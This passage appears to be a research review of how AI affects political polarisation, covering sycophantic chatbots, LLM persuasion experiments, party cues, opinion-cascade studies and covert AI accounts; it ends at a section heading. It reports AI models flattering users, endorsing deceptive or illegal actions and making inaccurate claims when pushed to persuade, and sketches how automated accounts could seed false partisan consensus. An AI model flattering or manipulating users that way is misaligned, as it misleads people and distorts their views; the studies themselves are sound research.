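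The finding that AI-assisted replies echo the posts they answer doesn't depend on how people were sorted in 2021. But the comments classed as AI-assisted are longer, which gives them more room to repeat a post's phrases. The researchers also report the echo only for replies written after ChatGPT's release, and similar replies from before then might have echoed posts just as much. Even a clear result would only describe what people wrote, and Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether anyone's beliefs changed.

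### Chatbots that agree with their users

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because researchers know who talked to an AI and can ask people what they think afterwards. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Brief conversations with a chatbot that validated people's opinions made their views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged those opinions had the opposite effect.

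An agreeable chatbot would amplify the existing divide over gun control because it favors neither side and would push both supporters and opponents further in the direction they already lean.

The experiments also support the argument from selective exposure. When people could choose, they consistently preferred the agreeable chatbot. They considered it unbiased and thought the chatbot that challenged them was highly biased. A person who wanted a neutral adviser might therefore pick a chatbot that reinforced their opinions.

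People enjoyed talking to the agreeable chatbot because it validated them, but their views became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. If these effects are separate, a developer could keep a chatbot friendly and avoid making its users' views more extreme by having it present evidence from both sides.

Rathje and colleagues' results matter most if ordinary chatbots behave like the agreeable ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, described in a 2025 version of the paper, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. A single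 interaction with an agreeable AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

These were personal quarrels, so the results may not carry over to politics. But according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the agreeable answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If chatbots treat political opponents the same way, they could increase affective polarisation as well as making opinions more extreme.

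This can happen even to people who aren't gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked participants to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose you guess that the rule is "even numbers in ascending order", but any ascending numbers will do. If a chatbot gives you 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14, it has told you nothing false, but you will become more confident in the wrong answer. An unmodified version of GPT had much the same effect on participants as a version told to confirm their guesses, and it raised their confidence by an average of 5.4 points. Participants who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule came across examples that contradicted their guesses. This matters for Simon and Altay's argument because being able to spot false claims does little to protect people from true claims that are presented selectively.

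Simon and Altay think the fear that sycophantic AI will create echo chambers is exaggerated. Most people still come across opposing views online and among people they know, and developers are trying to make their models less sycophantic, though companies also have a commercial reason to keep users happy. Simon and Altay add that people already choose partners who share their politics, so an AI companion that reinforced their views would be nothing new.

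But this reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They argue that AI will persuade few people because people avoid views they disagree with, but also that agreeable AI will do little harm because people keep encountering those views. Both can be partly true, but the more people avoid such views, the more an agreeable chatbot should worry us. An agreeable partner also has their own opinions and will sometimes object.

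Sycophancy fits amplification better than creation because it needs an opinion to start from, though that opinion may be very slight. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot affirms a user's hunch and the user returns with a bolder version, until even a perfectly rational person can become confident of something false. Many people might move from a hunch to a firm position this way on an unfamiliar political issue. They would divide along party lines only if Democrats and Republicans had started with different hunches, or if they learned in some other way which position belonged to their side.

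## Does AI persuasion push opposing sides apart or move them together?

A message can change people's minds on a divisive subject without dividing them further. Suppose support for a new immigration programme averages 70 on a 100-point scale among Democrats and 50 among Republicans. If members of both parties read a good argument for the programme and their support rises by 5 points, the programme becomes more popular but the partisan gap is still 20 points.

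In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed survey experiments in which people with different politics received the same information. Both sides generally moved in the direction of the information, by small and similar amounts, and Coppock argued that this is the usual result. He found little evidence of backlash, in which an opposing argument strengthens people's existing opinions.

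Party cues can work differently from arguments. For example, repeating Donald Trump's false statements moved Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. So an AI-written argument for tighter border controls might move both parties the same way, while a message presenting border control as Trump's cause might drive them apart.

### Who hears which side

Even arguments that persuade everyone equally can widen the gap between opposing sides if people mostly hear their own side's arguments. Suppose each party sends messages for its own position, and a person who heard only one party's messages would move *t* points towards that party's position. Each person gets a share *s* of their messages from their own side and the rest from the other.

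Democrats then move *st* points in the Democratic direction because of their own side's messages and (1 − *s*)*t* points back because of the Republican ones, a net shift of *t*(2*s* − 1) points. Republicans move the same distance in the opposite direction, so the gap grows by 2*t*(2*s* − 1) points.

If the starting gap is 20 points and *t* is 5, the gap stays at 20 when people hear both sides equally (*s* = 0.5), because the effects cancel out. It grows to 26 if 80% of messages come from people's own side, and to 30 if all of them do. The gap shrinks when people hear more from the other side than from their own.

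This formula assumes that both parties send the same number of messages, that every message is equally persuasive to everyone, and that the effects add up. If only the Democrats campaigned and reached everybody, both parties would move 5 points towards the Democratic position and the gap would not change. If they reached only Democrats, the gap would grow by 5 points.

Whether one party has better arguments matters less to the gap. Suppose Democratic messages move people 7 points and Republican ones 3, and *s* is 0.8. Democrats move 5 points away from the Republicans, and Republicans move 1 point away from the Democrats. The gap still grows by 6 points, as it did when both parties' messages moved people 5 points, but the country has shifted towards the Democrats overall.

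The result changes more if people respond differently to the two sides. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, so messages from the other side may have more effect than messages from one's own. The last column of this table supposes that they move people three times as far (7.5 points against 2.5):

| Share of messages from one's own side | Final gap if both sides' messages work equally well | Final gap if the other side's messages move people three times as far |
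|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 80% | 26 | 21 |
| 100% | 30 | 25 |

In the last column, the gap narrows unless more than 75% of messages come from people's own side. If opposing messages caused a backlash and pushed people away, the gap would grow whatever mix of messages they heard.

Experiments on AI persuasion can estimate *t*, but they say little about *s*, because the researchers usually decide which argument each person hears.

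### How far chatbots move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

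In an average version of the experiment, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, so the others must have moved less than average. If half the participants had disagreed, for example, the other half would have moved about 3.6 points. With effects of that size, the gap between supporters and opponents would narrow unless more than about four-fifths of the messages each group heard came from its own side.

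About 36–42% of the persuasive effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

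Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on its *post-training*, the further training it receives after learning to predict text, than on the amount of computing used to train it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times the computing of the largest ones then available would add only 3.2 points.

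The researchers then tried to make chatbots more persuasive by training a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Groups on both sides of an issue could therefore afford a persuasive chatbot, which makes the formula's assumption of equal supply more plausible.

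Across the experiments, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions increased it by up to 27%. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that draw on psychology did worse than the general instruction to be persuasive: *moral reframing*, or arguing from the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

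Personalisation made little difference. Giving a model details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Targeting is therefore likely to affect the partisan gap mainly by changing who hears a message rather than how well it works.

The persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. If Democrats and Republicans each listened mainly to their own side's chatbots, they could still end up believing different falsehoods.

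### Chatbots against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with existing campaign adverts. Its first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 American participants. Some watched a pro-immigration advert of 30 to 60 seconds, while others talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The experiment measured the share of people who would let illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees reserved for a state's residents. The advert raised this share by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

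On a second issue, the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the advert blank, so the researchers used the result for an advert from their earlier study. They estimated its effect at 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

That earlier study found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may have gained an advantage. But the comparison was not quite equal, because a typical participant read about 600 words from the chatbot, which probably takes longer than watching a short advert. The measure also counted people as persuaded if they went from neutral to slightly in favour, so a 20-point change in the share of supporters can reflect fairly small changes of opinion.

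The second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, is more useful for the question of polarisation. The researchers asked for people's opinions first, then had each chatbot argue the opposite. In the formula's terms, *s* was zero. These were the effects, in percentage points, for the two issues combined:

| Model | People who opposed the policy, after hearing the case for it | People who supported the policy, after hearing the case against it |
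|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

With every model, the two camps moved towards each other. The experiment did not measure polarisation itself, and Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers test models for it next.

All four models had more success arguing for the liberal position. The models may be better at making liberal arguments, or conservatives may have been easier to persuade. The choice of issues or the people who signed up for the survey could also explain the difference.

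The advice to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect. In an analysis of 4,790 conversations, people's views shifted more when the chatbot urged them to take a specific action, such as contacting a representative, and less when it challenged or rebutted them. But a chatbot might rebut people more because they are resisting, so these patterns don't establish what caused the change.

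These models all date from 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but general ability is a poor guide to how much more. Grok 4 did well on tests of expert knowledge but was the least persuasive model here, and the gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues expected from an enormous increase in computing.

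### What happened when voters heard from the other side

In Hause Lin and colleagues' 2024 election experiment, pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots moved each candidate's likely voters towards the opponent, even though a candidate's name is a party cue, which might make views of candidates harder to change than views of policies. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to their preferences. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that even people with strong partisan identities changed their views.

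If every Trump voter talked to the Harris chatbot and every Harris voter to the Trump one, the shifts of 3.9 and 1.5 points would bring the two groups about 5 points closer. The gap might also narrow if each group talked to a mix of the two chatbots, since the chatbots had less effect on a candidate's existing supporters. The team ran similar experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts vote about legalising psychedelic drugs.

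Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns. It also quotes political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful, because models' knowledge varies by subject.

However, AI-written messages reinforced people's existing beliefs in studies by the sociologist Robb Willer, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Willer thought that foreign or domestic groups might use AI agents to flood social media with divisive content during the 2026 midterms. His results are compatible with Lin's, because AI can draw people together with messages from the other side and still push them apart with messages from their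 own.

Campaigns have some reason to target the other side's voters, because winning one over is worth more than mobilising a supporter, and chatbots seem to work best on people who disagree. But those people have the least reason to answer a campaign's text message. Supporters are easier to reach, and campaigns also need their money and turnout.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Some researchers have tried to use AI to narrow divides. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes an experiment in which 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The study excluded those who chose 4 (keep aid at its current level). The rest talked with one of two versions of GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version used fact-checked arguments to try to persuade them to choose 4, while the other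 discussed the subject without trying to change their minds.

The first chatbot moved people an average of 0.39 points closer to the middle than the second did. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most people did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. A month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in a survey that looked unrelated, and the effect was still detectable.

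Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. This could have made their views more extreme, which would exaggerate the benefit of the other chatbot. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the comparison group did not change. A few minutes with a validating chatbot made views more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but Walter's result suggests that this doesn't always happen.

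In a second experiment, Walter compared three ways of persuading people to take a middle position on immigration. Some talked to GPT-4o, some talked to a person from the opposing side who would earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and some read a list of arguments. People moved towards the middle in all three groups, although the change after talking to another person was too small to distinguish from chance. The differences between the groups were also too small to be conclusive, so the chatbot had no clear advantage over the list of arguments.

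Every group in this experiment received arguments, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint, and some of those who remained would have drifted towards it even without arguments, through the same regression to the mean that may explain the Reddit result. The first experiment avoided this problem because both of its groups would have drifted in the same way.

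Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans to test whether a chatbot's manner matters as well as its arguments. Participants talked to GPT-4o-mini about the one of four issues on which they held the most extreme opinion: Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy. One chatbot argued against them bluntly. Another also argued against them, but acknowledged their views and asked questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

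Both kinds of argument made people's opinions less extreme than the control group's, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the chatbot that listened also improved people's feelings towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 to 0.31 standard deviations depending on the measure. A third version, which acknowledged people's views but asked no questions, did not clearly improve on the control group. The chatbot that listened also made people more willing to discuss the issue with a human opponent than the blunt chatbot did.

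Position polarisation and affective polarisation can respond to different things. In Walter's first experiment, the chatbot moved opinions and helped people understand those who disagreed, but did not make them like their opponents more. In the second, it slightly strengthened participants' belief that opponents shared their moral values, but those who had talked to it gave no more money to an opponent than the other groups did. Feelings measured straight after a conversation, as in Hruschka and Appel's study, may also not last. The warmth that Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbot produced had largely gone within a week.

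### Is the middle the right place to end up?

A move towards the centre of a scale is easy to measure but may not be an improvement. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone who goes from 7 to 4 after a short chat may have reconsidered, may be tired, or may be deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. People with moderate positions can also still despise one another.

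The objection is strongest for culture-war issues. Keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level is a clear compromise, but people who disagree about abortion may start from moral principles that have no agreed midpoint. Neither Walter nor Hruschka and Appel tested abortion. Hruschka and Appel add that moderation is a poor goal when one side defends equal rights and the other wants to deny them.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose a different aim, which is to help people understand their own values by confronting them with a serious opposing case. Achieving this might not change the partisan gap. Their prototype, CONSIDER, summarises a user's opinion, checks the summary with them and then presents the opposing view. They have not yet tested whether it works, and they warn that challenging beliefs close to someone's identity may entrench those beliefs.

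### Would people choose these chatbots?

Simon's objection that people can ignore a chatbot outside an experiment applies to these studies too. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the most persuasive conversations are long and full of facts, and so require effort from people. Their participants stayed longer than they had to, which suggests people may be willing to make that effort, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

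Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the validating one. This fits the preference for agreeable chatbots that Rathje and colleagues found. If people can choose between the two, many will probably choose the validating one, which raises *s*.

A chatbot's manner may make people more willing to use it. People who talked to Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot were much more willing to talk to it again than those who argued with the blunt one, by 1.35 standard deviations. In Walter's second experiment, people enjoyed talking to the AI more than talking to a human opponent or reading the arguments. But people who like a chatbot they used in a study may not seek it out on their own.

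Walter suggests that schools, charities or public bodies could offer such tools. Braver Angels, an American group that tries to reduce polarisation, already has an AI system for practising difficult political conversations. But the most hostile partisans are unlikely to want to practise talking to opponents. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest building something similar into general-purpose assistants, so that anyone who raises a moral controversy gets a serious opposing argument instead of flattery. This would reach many more people, but it would also let AI companies decide which controversies deserve an opposing argument and what that argument should be.

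### The penalty for using AI

People may also object to receiving political messages from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them. Depending on the version they read, the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim would be to inform or to persuade.

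People judged the AI version more harshly on five of six measures in both countries. On 7-point scales, they rated it 0.58 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.55 points less acceptable in Britain, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, expected it to do less good, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Openly trying to persuade people lowered ratings by a similar amount, but increased the perceived threat to their freedom much more than using AI did.

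On the sixth measure, people were no less willing to talk to the AI than to a human, so their disapproval may not stop them from talking to it. Nor does disapproval necessarily stop them from being persuaded. Participants in the studies by Lin and by Hruschka and Appel knew they were talking to AI, and many still changed their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description of a conversation, so their study cannot show whether disapproval would make the arguments less convincing.

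A party that sends chatbots to its opponents' supporters could therefore narrow the partisan gap in opinion while increasing affective polarisation, because those voters would move closer to its views but like the party less. In the United States, people who already felt cold towards their opponents penalised AI more heavily on most measures, so the reaction may be worst among the most hostile voters.

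The experiment only tested campaigns that participants disagreed with, so it is unclear whether people would mind AI as much if their own side used it. If they minded it less, they would avoid their opponents' chatbots but accept their own party's, and would hear even more from people who already agreed with them. However, one British result suggests that chatbots might reach some voters who currently hear little from either side. People who usually avoid political conversations were more receptive to talking to an AI, relative to a human, than other people were.

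## Can a divide be created on an issue where none existed?

People who talk to a chatbot about immigration usually have an opinion already, so the persuasion experiments can't show whether AI could divide people who don't already disagree. New issues are a better test. If Democrats and Republicans hold similar views on a subject, or none, AI content has no partisan divide to amplify, and any gap that opens must be new.

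### Ten versions of the same country

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) reported two online experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. They wrote 20 statements about possible future controversies and tested them beforehand to minimize existing opinions and party leanings. Bloomberg Opinion's *What Caused Donald Trump* gives three of them: companies should pay tax where they are headquartered rather than where they earn their revenue, the United States should ban cryptocurrencies, and AI software should look for online blackmail in email.

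In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to ten separate groups, or "worlds", and asked them in turn whether they agreed with each statement. In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far in their own world. The statement appeared in blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple if the parties were level. Each answer updated the information for the next person, and nobody knew that other worlds existed.

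The idea came from a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. When they could see what others in their group had chosen, a song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another. The best songs never came last and the worst never came first, but almost any other result was possible.

On 13 of the 20 statements in the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. If party positions came from people's values, each statement should have appealed to the same party in every world.

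The gaps were also much larger when people could see the party information. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average partisan gap was 29 percentage points with the information and 10 without it. Among the rest, it was 21 points with the information and 8 without it.

Unrelated opinions became linked too, but the links differed greatly between worlds. The way opinions went together in one world explained, on average, only 3% of the variation in how they went together in another. In one world, most Republicans agreed with statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, and most Democrats disagreed, while the sides were reversed on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. Someone who saw only this world might have attributed the pattern to conservatives' respect for tradition.

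### How one statement ended up on opposite sides

One of the statements was about students' character. In world 7, most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans disagreed, while in four other worlds the majorities were reversed. The wording was the same in each world and participants were randomly assigned to worlds, so the statement itself can't explain the reversal.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first Democrat to see the statement agrees and the first Republican disagrees. The third person sees it in blue, with a note that Democrats are more likely to agree. In the experiment, 62% of answers matched the earlier majority in the person's own party, compared with 51% when people could not see the party information. If 62% of Democrats agree and 62% of Republicans disagree, agreement will be 24 points higher among Democrats (62% against 38%). If the first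 two people had answered the other way round, it would be 24 points higher among Republicans.

An early lead soon becomes hard to reverse. Suppose people have seen the blue label from the start and followed it at this rate. After ten answers, five from each party, there is still a 13% chance that Republicans have agreed more often than Democrats. After 100 answers, the chance is about 0.5%.

The first ten people were only about 4% of each world, but the gap between the Democrats and Republicans among them was a good predictor of the gap among everyone who came later (a correlation of 0.67). It predicted the later gap almost as well (0.65) when Macy and colleagues counted only the people after the first 100. The gap in the worlds without party information was a much worse predictor (0.18).

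That contrast is probably exaggerated. The gaps in the worlds without party information were small and came from only 463 people, so they were partly due to chance, and a measure with so much chance in it can't predict much. The paper also reports 0.43 for what seems to be the same comparison.

The design also helped early leads last. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a one-point lead looked the same as a forty-point lead. In the song experiment, people saw download counts, so each download of an unpopular song improved its position slightly. A later analysis found that the charts were drifting back towards the rankings people produced when they couldn't see one another's choices. Macy and colleagues argue that showing only the leading party is realistic, because people usually know which party supports a policy but not how many of its voters do. But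 an early lead might fade where people can see that the parties are nearly level.

### When people already lean one way

The second experiment used the same statements but turned the survey into a game. Its 2,310 participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before giving their own opinion, they also had to choose an explanation for their party's position.

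The researchers expected the game to make people follow earlier answers more closely, but people followed them less closely. In the worlds with party information, 88% of participants made at least one prediction that went against the trend, probably because explaining a position had made them think about the statement itself. The worlds without party information now predicted the final gaps better than the first ten people's answers did (0.69 versus 0.42). The parties still changed sides between worlds, but less often.

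Early answers therefore matter most when people have little reason to prefer one side. None of the 20 statements was completely free of earlier opinion, and Republicans in the first experiment tended to agree with one another even without party information. People have much stronger views on hot-button issues, and Macy and colleagues say that religious and cultural commitments obviously shape opinions on reproductive rights. Their experiments can explain how people divide over a new controversy, but explain little about why people disagree over abortion today.

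The experiments probably made party influence stronger than it usually is. The researchers used party colours and began each question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", participants had nothing at stake, and no rival campaign argued against the early trend. But participants also could not talk to one another or hear the same message repeatedly in the news, which probably made party influence weaker. The researchers did not check whether anyone held the same opinion a day later.

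### Do people follow their party on real policies?

Research on party cues fills some of these gaps. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used Donald Trump's habit of supporting both sides of an issue. As BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* explains, they surveyed 1,300 Americans, telling some that Trump had taken a liberal position and others that he had taken a conservative one. The liberal group, for example, heard that he supported a minimum wage of more than $10 an hour. Many people moved towards whichever position they heard he held. Strong Republicans and people who knew less about politics were among the most likely to move.

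The issues included abortion, immigration and guns, so a party cue can have some effect even on old culture-war subjects. But these people were responding to a party leader whom most of them already loved or hated, and a cue from an unknown account would have less effect.

Part of the effect lasts at least a few days. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed Americans where Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policies, such as foreign aid and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. This moved people about half a point towards their own side's position on a seven-point scale, and about half of that effect remained three days later. The remaining effect was no weaker among people who had not given an opinion in the first survey, so participants were not just remembering and repeating their earlier answers.

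Parties can also change people's minds on policies with real consequences. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same Danes five times around 2010 and 2011, when major parties unexpectedly decided to cut a widely used unemployment insurance programme by half, and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. Both times, the parties' supporters moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Some went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

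People do not always follow their party, however. In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party cues still influenced people with a personal stake in a policy, but did not turn them against their own interests. The effect was also more limited in Norway. *Do voters follow?* (2021) tracked opinion there before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging, and found that parties influenced only some groups of voters at some stages of the debate.

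Party cues may have the most power on new issues, because people know so little about these issues. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder did not. A chatbot that explained a new policy before people learned which party supported it might therefore make a partisan divide less likely.

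### New issues in a divided country

In all of these studies, people already felt attached to a party. Macy's participants split over students' character because they cared what other Democrats and Republicans thought. This new split depended on party loyalties that existed before the experiment. AI content might create a divide on a particular issue in the same way, by relying on an older division between the parties.

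*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study the effect of these loyalties. In the model, people want to make the same choice as their own party and the opposite choice from the other party. Which desire is stronger largely determines whether the parties divide over a new issue.

Suppose the parties are the same size, and 60% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans support a new policy. Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, is 20 among Democrats and 12 among Republicans. If matching one's own party counts twice as much as opposing the other, a Republican's reason to support the policy is 2 × 12 = 24 and their reason to oppose it is 20, so they support it. Democrats have even more reason to support it, so everyone ends up in favour.

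If opposing the other party counts twice as much, a Republican weighs 12 in favour against 2 × 20 = 40, and rejects the policy. Democrats begin to turn away from it too, because they weigh 20 in favour against 2 × 12 = 24. But as Republican support falls, Democrats have less reason to oppose the policy, so they come back to it. The parties end up completely divided over a policy that most people in both supported at the start.

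Nettasinghe and colleagues conclude that news coverage of small party differences can turn them into large ones. They also find that more contact between the parties can increase polarisation. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people move towards the other side when they hear its arguments, but people in the model see only their opponents' choices, not the reasons for them. Real people are also less single-minded than those in the model, as the Danish results on self-interest suggest.

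A divide that begins this way may be hard to undo. *Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021) simulated 100 politicians in two equal parties, who started with random opinions on ten issues. Each politician repeatedly compared themselves with another, moving closer if the two were similar and further away if they were different. Belonging to different parties counted as a difference. When party and opinions had equal weight and tolerance was moderate, two politicians who disagreed by a tenth of the maximum would move closer 99% of the time if they were in the same party, but apart 62% of the time if they were not.

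In the model, polarisation rose suddenly when party loyalty or intolerance passed a critical level. Reducing it again required a much larger change in the other direction, because the parties now disagreed about the issues as well. In some versions, the parties stayed polarised even when party loyalty fell to zero. If the public behaved like this, removing AI content would not necessarily remove a divide that the content had created.

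The researchers also added a new issue to the model on which everyone strongly agreed, to represent a shared threat such as a pandemic. If the issue was important enough, it brought the parties together on other issues too, but otherwise the old disagreements spread to it. They think something similar happened with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. They have not fitted the model to real data, and it describes small groups such as legislatures, so its tipping points may not exist among voters.

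### Could AI accounts go first?

Macy's experiments suggest how someone might use AI accounts, although the experiments did not involve any. Whoever supplies the first visible responses to a new issue may be able to decide which party takes which side, and automated accounts can respond within seconds. An operator who wanted to show each party a different false consensus, as in the school-uniform example, might need only a few early accounts instead of a swarm. If enough real partisans followed, each false consensus would become real, and the operator could shut down the accounts without ending the disagreement.

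AI accounts might change only which party takes which side of an issue. In Macy's experiments, large gaps opened between the parties no matter who answered first, because the researchers showed everyone which party favored the position more. AI accounts would create a divide only if nobody else was going to connect the issue to a party.

On national issues, politicians and broadcasters usually make that connection, and they have the leading role in Zaller's theory. In one of his examples, ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their minds about wage and price controls after Richard Nixon imposed them in 1971. A statement from a party leader would probably have more influence than hundreds of anonymous accounts. The accounts would have a better chance on a local or obscure issue that leaders had ignored, though fewer people would be paying attention.

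No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when AI agents with party labels are the first to take sides on a new issue. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one of the closest, gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a party identity and an opinion, then had it talk to American partisans, 1,983 of whom completed the first stage. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with someone from its own party or agreeing with someone from the other. This shows that AI can make use of party labels, but the experiment tested whether doing so could reduce division, not whether it could create it.

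Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a design closer to Macy's but without political parties. They passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease around a grid of 25 positions for eight rounds. At each position, a person or an AI agent read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept and rewrote it. The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1. The variance of the scores fell from almost 1 to 0.45 in a network of people, and to 0.20 in one that was half people and half AI.

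The AI agents may have helped people agree, but the researchers ran each of these two networks only once, so the difference could be chance. The instructions also encouraged agreement. When the researchers told agents in all-AI networks to give their own opinions instead, the final variance was 0.57 rather than 0.36.

The proportion of AI agents in a group may also matter. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, a small proportion of agents helped people agree sooner without changing what they agreed on. Groups settled on more abstract expressions that drew less on human experience only when there were many agents. If politics worked the same way, a few AI accounts might make a divide form sooner without changing which side people took. But the agents in that experiment were trying to reach agreement, while an operator's accounts would be trying to prevent it.

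Researchers could test AI first movers more cheaply by simulating the human participants too, but the results would be hard to trust. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* paired each of 391 people with an AI agent that had the same background, starting opinion and messages to read. The agents poorly reproduced the changes in people's opinions. Bang and colleagues found that language models also exaggerate how closely opinions follow party, so simulated Democrats and Republicans might divide over a new issue more readily than real ones.

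## What AI-made campaign ads and covert networks are about

Campaigns, foreign governments and people who run social media pages for profit can all use AI to write about any subject. If it were easy to divide people over something new, some of them would probably be doing it by now. Most of the content that researchers and journalists have traced uses already familiar quarrels, although a 2025 row about a restaurant's logo is harder to classify.

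### Counting the adverts of 2026

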